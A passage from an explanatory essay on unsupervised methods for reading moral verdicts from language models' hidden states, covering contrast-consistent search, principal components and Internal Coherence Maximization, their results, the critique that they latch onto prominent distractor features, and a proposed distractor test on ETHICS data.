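The probe's lead shrank within matched pairs, and in Dutch it disappeared. A sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are, which are nearly the same within a pair. Part of the probe's advantage in AUROC therefore seems to come from learning to ignore such differences. A regression on probability, length and word frequency, fitted to the same training sentences, could have tested this. The study did compare the probes with prompts that contained a few solved examples, and the probes were more accurate for every model and all three English collections.

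The study also checked that its probes had not learned to detect strange sentences in general. It used pairs where both sentences are grammatical but only one is plausible, such as an actor winning an award or a battle. The probes did worse than sentence probability at picking out the plausible one. The tests on rude and imprudent acts suggested earlier would serve the same purpose for a moral probe.

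A program can produce the grammar labels because shuffling the words of a sentence almost always makes it ungrammatical. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 check 5,000 damaged sentences, it judged only about 6% of them grammatical. This method has no obvious moral counterpart, because no mechanical edit reliably turns an innocent act into a wrong one. Replacing "true" with "false" turns a report to one's boss into a lie, but someone still has to judge that the lie is wrong.

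## How do methods without moral labels work, and how well do they score?

Researchers can also look for a model's moral verdicts without training on human moral labels. They rely instead on rules that correct answers should follow, such as that an act can't be both wrong and not wrong. A probe trained this way can't have learned the annotators' labels, so the first premise of the circularity argument doesn't hold for it. But people still choose the questions and scenarios, and researchers still score the probe against human labels.

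### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a linear probe on hidden states without labels. They designed it for questions with clear answers, such as whether cats are mammals. Applied to the sentence about the dog, it would work like this:

1. Write the question with both answers. The first text, x⁺, is "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat. Was this wrong? Yes". The second, x⁻, is the same except that it ends in "No". Together they form a contrast pair.
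2. Run the model on both texts and store the last token's hidden states. Do the same for several hundred other scenarios.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" hidden states from each "Yes" hidden state, and the average of all the "No" ones from each "No" one.
4. Train a probe p, which turns each hidden state into a probability that the text is true, to minimise the average over all pairs of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

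5. Average the two readings, ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))], and answer "Yes" if the result is above one half.

Step 3 is needed because the two texts differ most obviously in their last word. Without this step, a probe could give every text ending in "Yes" a probability of 1 and every text ending in "No" a probability of 0. It would then have zero loss in step 4 while calling every act wrong. The subtraction gives both groups an average of zero in every direction, so a weighted sum can no longer separate them by their last word.

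The two terms of the loss each rule out a useless solution that the other allows:

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first term penalises a probe that scores both answers as true or both as false. A probe that always gives 0.5 would satisfy that term, so the second term penalises scores near 0.5. A probe that always gives 0 would satisfy the second term but not the first. If the probe gives the two texts about the dog 0.9 and 0.2, step 5 averages 0.9 and 1 − 0.2 to get 0.85, and the verdict is "wrong".

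A probe that gives 0 and 1 has the same loss as one that gives 1 and 0, so CCS sorts the questions into two groups without showing which group means "wrong". Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy both ways on each test set and kept the higher figure. This choice adds almost no information about individual scenarios, but a probe that was right on 40% of a test set would be reported as 60% accurate.

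Burns and colleagues also describe a way to tell which group is the true one without labels. Suppose the probe puts "feeding the dog expired meat was wrong" and "watering the plants was wrong" in different groups. If one group contains true statements and the other false ones, the claim that both acts were wrong must be false, so the group containing that claim is the false one. They say this is possible in principle but did not use it in their evaluation.

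### What CCS achieved

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. The datasets covered sentiment, topics, story endings and general knowledge, but not ethics. These are the average accuracies for five of the models, leaving out one that had been trained on most of the datasets:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model's answers | 62.8% |
| Model's answers, with a balanced cut-off | 67.2% |
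| CCS | 71.2% |
| Linear probe trained on labels | 83.7% |

When Burns and colleagues moved the cut-off so that the model gave each answer equally often, CCS's lead over the plain answers shrank by more than half. The adjustment was appropriate because they had balanced the labels in every dataset. The remaining 4-point lead varied by model. CCS scored 71.5% on T5, compared with 58.8% for the adjusted answers, but 62.1% on RoBERTa, compared with 64.3%. All six models are now old, so these results are weak evidence of how CCS would compare with a current model's answers.

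The labelled probe scored 12.5 points higher than CCS on the same kind of hidden states, but it may have learned part of the task from its labels.

Burns and colleagues also tried to separate the information in a model from the answers it gives. They put a list of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The hidden states seem to have kept information that the answers lost, but the unusual prompt may simply have disrupted the model, since the researchers found that a list of correct answers had a similar effect. Most of the other models' answers hardly changed.

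*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) tested CCS in 16 models on a subject closer to ethics, using pairs of harmful and safe statements such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy exceeded 62.5% at about half the layers and reached 75% at 28% of them. In smaller models, it reached 75% at fewer than 2% of layers.

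These results are modest, and a researcher would need labels to find the layers that score well. The harmful statements also tend to be both false and offensive, so a probe could separate the pairs by detecting falsehood alone.

### Using the direction of greatest variation

The loss in step 4 may matter less than the contrast pairs. Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method based on principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. If x₁ to xₙ are lists of numbers with an average of zero, the first principal component is the direction v of length one that maximises

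(1/n) Σ (v·xᵢ)²

Another method takes the difference between the two normalised hidden states in each contrast pair, finds the first principal component of these differences, and splits the questions at zero along that component. It scored 70.1%, about a point below CCS.

Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, applied principal components to the pleasantness comparisons in the utilitarianism part of ETHICS. Their best-known result uses text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model that turns a whole text into one list of numbers. They ran it on each situation by itself, standardised the numbers, and found the first component v without using the labels. To compare situations S and T, they computed

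v·x_S − v·x_T

This single number correctly predicted which situation was more pleasant 73.9% of the time. BERT-large had reached 74.6% after fine-tuning on the whole training set of about 14,000 labelled pairs.

The method still used labels. Freire and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the score, which used the training labels to decide which end of the component meant "pleasant" and where to put the cut-off. A handful of labels could have been enough to show which end was which, so their use doesn't explain the accuracy. Freire and colleagues also point out that choosing the texts is a form of supervision. The benchmark's writers produced situations that differ in pleasantness, and in a collection of news reports the first component would probably track something else.

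Selection matters more, because a researcher without labels would not have known which combination of model, prompt and way of comparing situations to trust. Freire and colleagues tried four families of models, five prompts and two ways of comparing, and 73.9% was an exceptional result. The first component's average accuracy was between 53% and 63%, depending on the model family and the way of comparing.

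The comparison with BERT-large also involves two different models, so it can't show that labels add little. When Freire and colleagues used 300 components instead of one, their best accuracy rose to 81.8%. But they then had to fit 300 weights to the labels, which makes the method an ordinary supervised probe on compressed data.

### Searching for labels that fit together

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) doesn't use hidden states at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, designed it to label a whole dataset using only the probabilities that a model gives to possible labels, such as "True" and "False". It searches for the set of labels D with the highest score

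U(D) = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each example xᵢ, the researchers put the other examples and their current labels in the prompt and record the probability the model assigns to the label yᵢ. I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two parts.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

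- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Cheating on the tests for a program is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests.

There are 16 ways to label these four claims true or false. If exactly one claim in each opposing pair can be true, four labellings remain. Two of these favour honesty in one pair and dishonesty in the other, so the labels in one pair don't help the model predict those in the other. The other two are the sensible labelling and its reverse. Both are consistent across the pairs, but the model assigns the sensible one a higher probability because it fits what "harmless" usually means. ICM therefore uses the wording of the claims to tell the sensible labelling from its reverse, whereas CCS needs a separate step.

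The number of possible labellings doubles with each new example, so the researchers search for a good one in small steps:

1. Give random labels to about eight examples.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds likelier in light of the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the highest score.
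4. Accept the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, accept the change with probability e^(−d/T).

The "temperature" T starts at 10 and gradually falls. With Wen and colleagues' settings, the search would accept a change that lowers the score by 5 points about 61% of the time at the start, and about 2% of the time after 1,000 steps. Accepting some bad changes early lets the search escape from a poor labelling that no single change would improve. This method is called simulated annealing.

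The contradiction count keeps the search from giving everything the same label, which would be very predictable but useless. The penalty is weak by itself. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, and the formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so each contradiction lowers the score by 2 points. If the model's probability for one label fell from 0.90 to 0.86, the score would drop slightly more than that. This may be why they found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, and why they added the repairs in step 3.

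To test the labels, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on them and compared the accuracy with that of CCS and of fine-tuning on human or reference labels:

| Task | CCS | ICM labels | Human or reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

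The last task is the closest to ethics. Each of its human training labels came from one annotator, while each test label came from a majority vote of four, so the training labels were probably noisier than the test labels.

ICM fails when the model does not already connect the question with the intended labels. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the correct answer was always the poem that mentioned the sun, but they asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. If ICM succeeds on moral items, the model must already connect words like "wrong" with something close to the annotators' standard.

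### Where the supervision comes from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, ask how a method can improve accuracy with no outside labels. They define the coherence of a set of labels as

log₂ P(y₁) + log₂ P(y₂ | y₁) + log₂ P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

where each probability also depends on the question. With the sign reversed, this is the number of bits Alice would need to send Bob the labels if both already had the language model. A search for coherence therefore looks for labels that are cheap to send. ICM's score is a close relative that predicts each label from all the others, not just the earlier ones.

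Labels can be encoded in fewer bits if the model's pretraining made them likely. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model already contains the supervision, and they describe the full process as semi-supervised. Their theory predicts that such methods work when the model closely approximates the process that produced the correct answers.

On moral questions, ICM therefore avoids the benchmark's annotators but not human moral opinion. People wrote most of the text that language models train on, and much of it praises or condemns what others do. ICM can show, without training a probe, that a model absorbed these opinions. It doesn't show whether the model reasons to a verdict or repeats what people usually say about such acts.

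ICM's elaborate search may not be necessary. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method that puts the model's own earlier answers in the prompt as examples, asks again, and repeats. The paper cites work in which this method produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute.

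### ICM on moral benchmarks

Alizadeh and colleagues tested ICM on moral judgments, using four models without chatbot training: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B. One benchmark was Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million everyday judgments, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. On a sample of 2,024 items, ICM's labels matched the human labels at least 81% of the time for every model. When asked directly, Llama-3.1-8B did only slightly better than guessing, and Llama-3.1-70B scored about 75%.

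They also used four of the five parts of ETHICS, leaving out virtue:

| Part of ETHICS | Model | Asked directly | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense morality | Mistral-7B | 67% | 96% |
| Deontology and justice | Llama-3.1-8B | about 58% | about 80% |
| Deontology and justice | Llama-3.1-70B | under 80% | 94% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 60% |
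| Utilitarianism | Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 82% |
| Utilitarianism | Mistral-7B | 49% | 60% |

Norm Bank includes the commonsense items from ETHICS, so the two benchmarks are not fully independent.

These results weaken the case for hidden moral knowledge. ICM uses the model's own output probabilities and no moral labels, and it scores 86% on commonsense items with Llama-3.1-8B, 21 points above the model's direct answers. If a supervised probe beat the direct answers by the same margin, the gap could therefore come from a poor way of asking the model.

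Some of ICM's gain probably has little to do with morality. Its prompts contain many examples, which show the model the format and can correct a misplaced cut-off, as four solved examples did in the logic task. A baseline prompt with randomly labelled examples would show how much the format helps by itself. Canavan and colleagues use this baseline, but Alizadeh and colleagues did not include it.

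Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low scores on utilitarianism to the difficulty of weighing consequences, but the wording of their prompt could also explain them. The prompt first asks which statement is "more useful" and then presents a claim about which is "more pleasant". Their sample item compares a young brother who giggles during hide-and-seek with one who gets tired enough to nap without whining. The nap is arguably more useful and the giggling more pleasant, so the two criteria could have favored different answers.

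Finally, Alizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned models on ICM's labels. This worked as well as fine-tuning on human labels on most parts of ETHICS, and slightly better on Norm Bank for three of the four models. This suggests that the annotators' labels added little that the models could not supply themselves. The comparison may not be exact, because, according to their description of the baselines, they fine-tuned chatbot versions of the models on the human labels and the original versions on ICM's labels.

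### Where human judgment remains

None of these methods removes people from the process:

| Choice | CCS | First principal component | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to ask | the question before "Yes" or "No" | any words added around the situation | the claim to be labelled |
| Which items to include | balanced sets of clear questions | situations that differ in pleasantness | benchmark items with high agreement |
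| Which answer means "wrong" | test labels | training labels | the wording of the claim |
| How to score the result | human labels | human labels | human labels |

The wording of a test sentence can convey much of the standard the annotators used. If Alizadeh and colleagues had dropped the word "clearly" from "What I did was clearly wrong", a model could lose a point for condemning a narrator who takes the last biscuit. They found a similar effect in a test on human rights, where models made fewer errors on claims that a group "should have" a right than on claims that it "has" the right. A claim that a group "has" a right can be read as a description of the world, so denying it isn't necessarily prejudice.

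Choosing the items requires judgment too, because CCS works best when each answer is correct half of the time. Suppose a true text has the value +1 along some direction and a false text has −1. In a balanced set, the texts ending in "Yes" average zero, so subtracting their average during normalisation changes nothing. If 95% of the acts are wrong, these texts average 0.9, and subtracting that leaves wrong acts at +0.1 and the others at −1.9. The true and false texts for most items then differ little along this direction, and a direction unrelated to the verdict may give a lower loss. Canavan and colleagues trained CCS and several other methods on unbalanced sets, and none was reliably accurate. Researchers need to know roughly which acts are wrong before they can build a balanced set of moral scenarios.

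ETHICS leaves out cases where annotators split evenly. No labelling could score well on those cases, and it would be unclear what a method without labels should find.

These methods are still scored against human labels, so the second premise of the circularity argument still holds. A method that accurately read a model's verdicts would score low if those verdicts differed from the annotators'. A high score is more informative than a low one if the model had not already seen the labels, because the method then had none to copy.

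### Were the answers in the training data?

ETHICS and its labels have been public since 2020, and Alizadeh and colleagues studied four models that were all trained after that. A model that had memorised the benchmark could reproduce the annotators' labels without evaluating the examples. Alizadeh and colleagues report no check for memorisation.

Wen and colleagues couldn't search the Llama models' training data for leaked benchmark answers, but they give three reasons to worry less about them. The models scored close to chance when asked directly, the researchers had rewritten two of the three benchmarks in a new format, and ICM also succeeded on data that was certainly not part of the model's original training. The last result shows that ICM can work without leaked answers, but it doesn't rule out that they contributed to the ETHICS results.

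The low direct scores are weaker evidence against memorisation than they seem. A model may have memorised a label but produce it only when a prompt full of similar examples makes the task clear, and ICM builds such prompts. On commonsense morality, Mistral-7B's ICM labels agreed with the benchmark 96% of the time, while the annotators in India agreed with it 93.9% of the time. The two figures come from different items, so the comparison is loose, but a small model that matches one group's labels more closely than other people do may have been trained on those labels.

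OLMo2-13B's training data is public, so researchers could search it for ETHICS items and their labels. They could also run ICM on scenarios written after a model's training ended. If accuracy stayed near 96% on new scenarios of the same difficulty, memorisation could not explain it.

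## Why do consistency methods find whatever feature is most prominent?

A probe trained without moral labels can't copy the annotators' verdicts, but its training doesn't require it to find moral verdicts. CCS only trains the probe to give the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question probabilities that add up to one and lie far from one half. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can meet these conditions. Their experiments suggest that CCS and similar methods find the most prominent feature, meaning the one that accounts for the most variation between the hidden states they compare.

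### Sorting scenarios by whether they mention an animal

Let h be 1 if a scenario mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a probe gives the text ending in "Yes" the probability p(x⁺) = h, and the text ending in "No" the probability p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two terms of the CCS loss are then

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0

min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))² = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The second term is zero because h is either 0 or 1, so either h or 1 − h must be 0. The averaged reading is ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h, so the probe answers "wrong" exactly when there is an animal:

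| Scenario | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Loss | Probe's verdict | Likely human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat | 1 | 0 | 0 | wrong | wrong |
| I took my dog to the park | 1 | 0 | 0 | wrong | not wrong |
| I stole my neighbor's bicycle | 0 | 1 | 0 | not wrong | wrong |
| I watered my neighbor's plants | 0 | 1 | 0 | not wrong | not wrong |

A probe that detected moral wrongness would also have zero loss, so the loss gives no reason to prefer it. The argument applies beyond the animal example, because there are 2ᴺ ways to sort N scenarios into two groups, and each has a probe with zero loss.

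Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, because the sigmoid only approaches these values, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a further theorem that covers probabilities in between. Given any probe and any other way of sorting the scenarios, we can replace both of the probe's probabilities with one minus their value wherever the two disagree. The altered probe matches the other sorting on every scenario and has the same loss as the original.

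For example, if a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the altered probe gives 0.1 and 0.8. The first term of the loss is 0.01 in both cases. The second term falls from 0.04 to 0.01, however, because the original loss checks only whether a probability is close to 0, not whether one is close to 1. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as an unmotivated quirk and use a symmetric version:

min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻))²

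This is 0.01 for both probes, so their totals are equal. Keeping the original version wouldn't help CCS find moral verdicts, because that version favors lower probabilities, which has nothing to do with morality.

### Why prominence decides the result

The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training would find them, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. The solution that training finds depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure.

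A linear probe can probably represent an arbitrary feature on a small dataset, because Cover's result implies that a probe on thousands of dimensions can fit almost any labelling of several hundred contrast pairs. Normalisation prevents the probe from classifying every act as wrong, but it does not rule out most other ways of sorting the scenarios.

It is less obvious how a label-free method could find animals, because both halves of a contrast pair mention the same dog. A direction that records only "animal" gives both halves the same reading, but CCS searches for a direction that gives them opposite readings. To explain this, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) cite evidence in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that language models also store combinations of features, such as whether exactly one of two features is present.

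To see how this works, let s be +1 for a text ending in "Yes" and −1 for one ending in "No". Let a be +1 if there is an animal and −1 otherwise, and let v be +1 if the act is wrong and −1 otherwise. A text is true when s·v is +1. Suppose the hidden state stores s, a, the combination s·a with strength A, and the truth value s·v with strength V, all along perpendicular directions. On a balanced set, normalisation removes s. Subtracting the "No" text from the "Yes" text then cancels a and leaves

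2A·a along one direction and 2V·v along another

The variances along these directions are 4A² and 4V². If A is larger than V, the first principal component sorts the scenarios by animals, even though the hidden state also contains a moral verdict.

CCS tends to favor the same direction. If X and Y are the readings of the two normalised halves along some direction, Laurito and colleagues write the variance of their difference as

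Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

The first two parts are large when the readings are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last part raises the variance when the two readings have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A direction with high variance therefore tends to give a low CCS loss. This argument doesn't prove what training will find, but it agrees with Farquhar and colleagues' measurements. CCS and the first principal component gave the same answer more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would have. That comparison slightly overstates the evidence, since any two reasonable methods tend to agree on easy questions.

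### Adding distractors on purpose

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea by adding features to three of the datasets that Burns and colleagues used: film reviews (IMDb), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and topic classification (DBpedia). They tested changes of prompt on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. They used three models: Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, T5-11B, and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with the first principal component and with k-means, which sorts points into two clusters, and ran each method from 50 random starting points.

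| Change to the prompt | Dataset | Result on Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| "Banana" or "Shed" added at random | IMDb | accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%; many CCS probes identified the added word 100% of the time |
| "Alice thinks it is positive" or "negative", at random | IMDb | the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment |
| Examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, misclassifies companies | DBpedia | almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies |
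| Instructions to read the question literally, with or without a "Professor Smith" | TruthfulQA | accuracy was higher than with the plain prompt |

The results for random words are the clearest because the words have no connection with the reviews. A probe trained on labels still did well, so the hidden states still contained the sentiment. But the methods didn't always find the distractor. On DBpedia, the first principal component and k-means still found the correct topic with the random words present, because the topic accounted for more of the variation. The random words also affected the instruction-trained T5 less, and Farquhar and colleagues had to state Alice's opinion five times to get a similarly clear effect.

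Farquhar and colleagues mention another possible explanation for the result of the experiment with Alice's stated opinion. The prompt gives her opinion as "positive" or "negative" and ends with one of the same two words, so the probe may have detected whether the words matched rather than anyone's opinion.

The implied opinion avoids this problem because Alice never gives a view on the final text. But only CCS was much affected, and the other two methods stayed accurate on companies. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, none of their CCS probes followed Alice, although the model's own answers largely did, with accuracy on companies falling from 96% to 39% when the examples showed her bias. A method without labels therefore recovered the correct answer from a model that mostly gave a wrong one, as Burns and colleagues had hoped. Laurito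 and colleagues suspect that Alice's implied view is less prominent in a model of this size than in Chinchilla. If so, the problem might be worse in larger models.

Researchers don't have to add a distractor for CCS to find one. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used contrast pairs made of simple statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are their results for LLaMA 30B:

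| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average probability, plain statements | Average probability, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

At the last and fourth-from-last layers, the probe had mostly learned to detect negation. It met the consistency conditions almost perfectly but was barely better than guessing at telling truth from falsehood. At the eighth-from-last layer, it had learned something else, which was no more useful for that task.

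Normalisation should have removed the difference between plain and negated statements, but these probes had a hidden layer, which can separate two groups with the same average. A linear probe couldn't use this shortcut on its normalised training data, so the table is more direct evidence of a weakness in CCS with flexible probes than in the linear version. Levinstein and Herrmann report that the other designs they tried had similarly poor accuracy.

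### Whose moral view did the method find?

A consistency method could in principle check more than negation. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proposes extending the CCS loss to many related claims, each worded in several ways, and measuring how close the probe's readings come to a probability distribution. This would rule out the animal probe, which outputs "Yes" both for whether feeding the dog expired meat was wrong and for whether it was acceptable, because both questions mention a dog.

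But stricter consistency checks could still let a probe find someone else's beliefs instead of the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues conjecture that it will remain hard to distinguish what a model knows from what it represents a character as believing. To predict text on the internet, a model has to keep track of what different political groups, cultures and famous people think. These beliefs are mostly consistent, so a probe that detects them can pass the same checks as one that detects the model's knowledge.

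Levinstein and Herrmann make a related argument with probabilities. For any claim A, Pr(A) + Pr(not A) = 1. This holds whether A is "the statement is true" or "most people believe the statement". Coherence therefore can't show which of these a probe has found.

On moral questions, a consistency method might find a utilitarian's verdict, a Catholic's verdict, the verdict of the workers who labelled ETHICS, or whatever a polite assistant would answer. Each can be consistent across thousands of scenarios. Researchers can often detect a simulated character by asking about facts she gets wrong, but for moral questions they usually compare the probe with human labels, which favors the annotators' verdict. If a model represents the typical annotator's verdict but reaches a different one itself, a method that finds the annotator's verdict would score higher than one that finds the model's own.

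In a 2022 essay, Burns anticipated part of this objection. He suggested that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and work out which one represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues reply that the list would be long, because models can represent many features and other people's beliefs are useful to models. I find their reply more convincing for morality than for arithmetic, since few people disagree about sums.

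A model trained only to continue text may have no moral view beyond those it attributes to various speakers. The prompt would then determine which of these views is most prominent. Researchers could look for a view of the model's own by repeating the search with prompts that name a priest, a utilitarian or no speaker. A verdict that stayed the same under all three would be a better candidate for the model's own view than one that changed with the speaker, although it might still be the view that most people hold.

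### Removing distractors before the search

Cluster-norm, the method that Laurito and colleagues propose, changes only the normalisation step:

1. Average the two hidden states in each contrast pair.
2. Group the pairs into clusters with similar averages.
3. Within each cluster, normalise the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately.
4. Train CCS, or find the first principal component, as before.

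In the animal example, averaging the two halves cancels everything that depends on the final answer, including s·a and s·v, and leaves a. The clusters therefore separate scenarios with animals from those without. Within the animal cluster, a is always +1, so s·a equals s, and normalisation removes it along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". The truth value s·v remains if the cluster contains similar numbers of wrong and harmless acts.

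These are the accuracies on film reviews with Mistral-7B:

| Distractor | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster-norm | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | First principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | First principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

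The gains are large in three of the four rows. Results for five other models were mostly similar, but cluster-norm made the probes worse for Phi-2 in the test with Alice's opinion.

Laurito and colleagues state that their method doesn't separate a model's knowledge from a simulated character's. The method also made almost no difference when they changed the prompt template. On a set of true and false claims, the first principal component scored 66% with a plain prompt and 79% with either the literal instructions or the Professor Smith prompt, whichever normalisation they used. The supervised probe scored 81% with all three prompts. This suggests that the truth was about equally easy to extract each time, and the prompt mainly changed how prominent it was.

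They also mention that cluster-norm assumes the average of the two halves contains no information about the correct answer, which could be a serious limit for moral data. A model may represent an act as cruel while it processes the scenario, before it reaches "Yes" or "No". Both halves would then contain this information, and so would their average. The clusters might separate wrong acts from harmless ones, and normalising within them would erase the verdict researchers were looking for. Even clusters based on topic could cause trouble, because nearly all the acts in a cluster about theft would be wrong.

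### Does ICM avoid the problem?

Wen and colleagues accept the objection to CCS and argue that mutual predictability answers it. Alizadeh and colleagues repeat the argument when they apply ICM to moral benchmarks. The mutual predictability term does rule out some labelings. For ICM to label scenarios by whether they mention animals, the model would have to expect "True" after the scenario "I took my dog to the park" and the claim "What I did was clearly wrong".

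ICM doesn't exclude labels that follow a feature unrelated to morality, such as whether a scenario involves animals, because it puts many labelled examples in the prompt and the model may pick up the pattern. Suppose the model gives each label an average log-probability of −0.11 when the labels follow moral wrongness, and −0.05 when they follow the presence of animals. With 1,000 scenarios and α = 50, the animal labels would score 3,000 points higher. Experiments would have to show whether a real model behaves this way.

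ICM didn't label the poems by whether they contained the word "sun", although that would have been simple and perfectly consistent. Wen and colleagues present this as a failure, which it is if the aim is to find their invented preference. But it also suggests that irrelevant words affect ICM less than "Banana" affected CCS. Another of their tests supports this, because accuracy on common misconceptions fell only moderately when they started the search from entirely wrong labels. The meaning of the questions presumably helped correct the later labels.

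A distractor may be more likely to mislead these methods when it is relevant to the question. Alice's opinion about an act is relevant to whether it was wrong, and so is what most people think. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues found that all the prompting and probing methods they tested performed worse when a dataset contained a highly prominent feature other than truth. Combining several predictors made the results more robust to some of these features but did not solve the problem. ICM also works through prompts, so its defenders need to show that it does better.

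### Contested moral questions

Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can only elicit concepts that are already prominent in the model. Ordinary moral wrongness is probably one such concept for the clear cases in ETHICS, but on contested questions several moral outlooks may be prominent at once.

Consider the claims that assisted dying is wrong and that abortion is wrong. A model trained on public debates may have learned that people who accept one claim often accept the other. Suppose it gives the label "True" a probability of 0.75 when the other claim has the label "True", and gives "False" a probability of 0.80 when the other has "False". The mutual predictability of each labelling, before multiplying by α, is then:

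| Assisted dying is wrong | Abortion is wrong | Sum of log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | −0.58 |
| False | False | −0.45 |
| True | False | −3.00 |
| False | True | −3.00 |

ICM would choose the permissive labelling by a narrow margin, and replacing "wrong" with "sinful" might reverse the result. In either case, the winning labels would show which outlook the model predicts more easily under that wording, not that the model had weighed the arguments or that one side was right. An unusual but consistent view, for example that assisted dying is wrong and abortion is not, would rank near the bottom.

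A probe's output can also overstate the model's confidence. Canavan and colleagues found that the methods they tested were often overconfident on normative questions. Levinstein and Herrmann explain that the CCS loss encourages this. A probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 to a statement and its negation has a loss of 0.16, while one that gives 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001, however confident the model is. A CCS reading of 0.99 on abortion is therefore not evidence that the model is nearly certain.

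### A distractor test for moral data

Alizadeh and colleagues report no test with an added distractor, but one would be easy to build from the commonsense part of ETHICS:

1. Choose 500 scenarios that annotators called wrong and 500 that they didn't.
2. Add "Alice thinks this was wrong" to a random half of each group, and "Alice thinks this was fine" to the rest. Her opinion then says nothing about the human verdict.
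3. Run CCS, the first principal component, ICM and a supervised probe on the scenarios with and without her opinion.
4. Measure how often each method agrees with the annotators and how often it agrees with Alice.
5. Repeat with several random assignments, with opinions that Alice states more than once, and with random words in place of opinions.

A method that is unaffected by Alice's answers should agree with her about 50% of the time, and one that always matches her answers should agree with the annotators about 50% of the time. If a method matches the annotators in half of the cases where they and Alice disagree, and matches Alice in the other half, it agrees with each of them 75% of the time overall. A researcher who reported only the agreement with the annotators could mistake this method for a fairly good moral probe.

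Some versions should express Alice's view without using the words in the answer, for example "Alice would have done the same". This would reduce the risk that a method detects matching words, as may have happened with the film reviews. ICM needs particular attention because its prompt would contain many examples with Alice's opinion next to a label. If the early labels happened to match her opinions, the model could easily continue the pattern by copying her opinions as labels.

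The test covers only distractors that researchers think of. In ordinary data, a distractor may also correlate with the verdict. If 80% of the wrong acts and 20% of the harmless ones involve unpleasant events, a method that detects only unpleasantness will be 80% accurate. Matched scenarios, in which equally unpleasant events happen with and without someone being at fault, would separate unpleasantness from wrongness.

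### Two ways to miss the model's verdict

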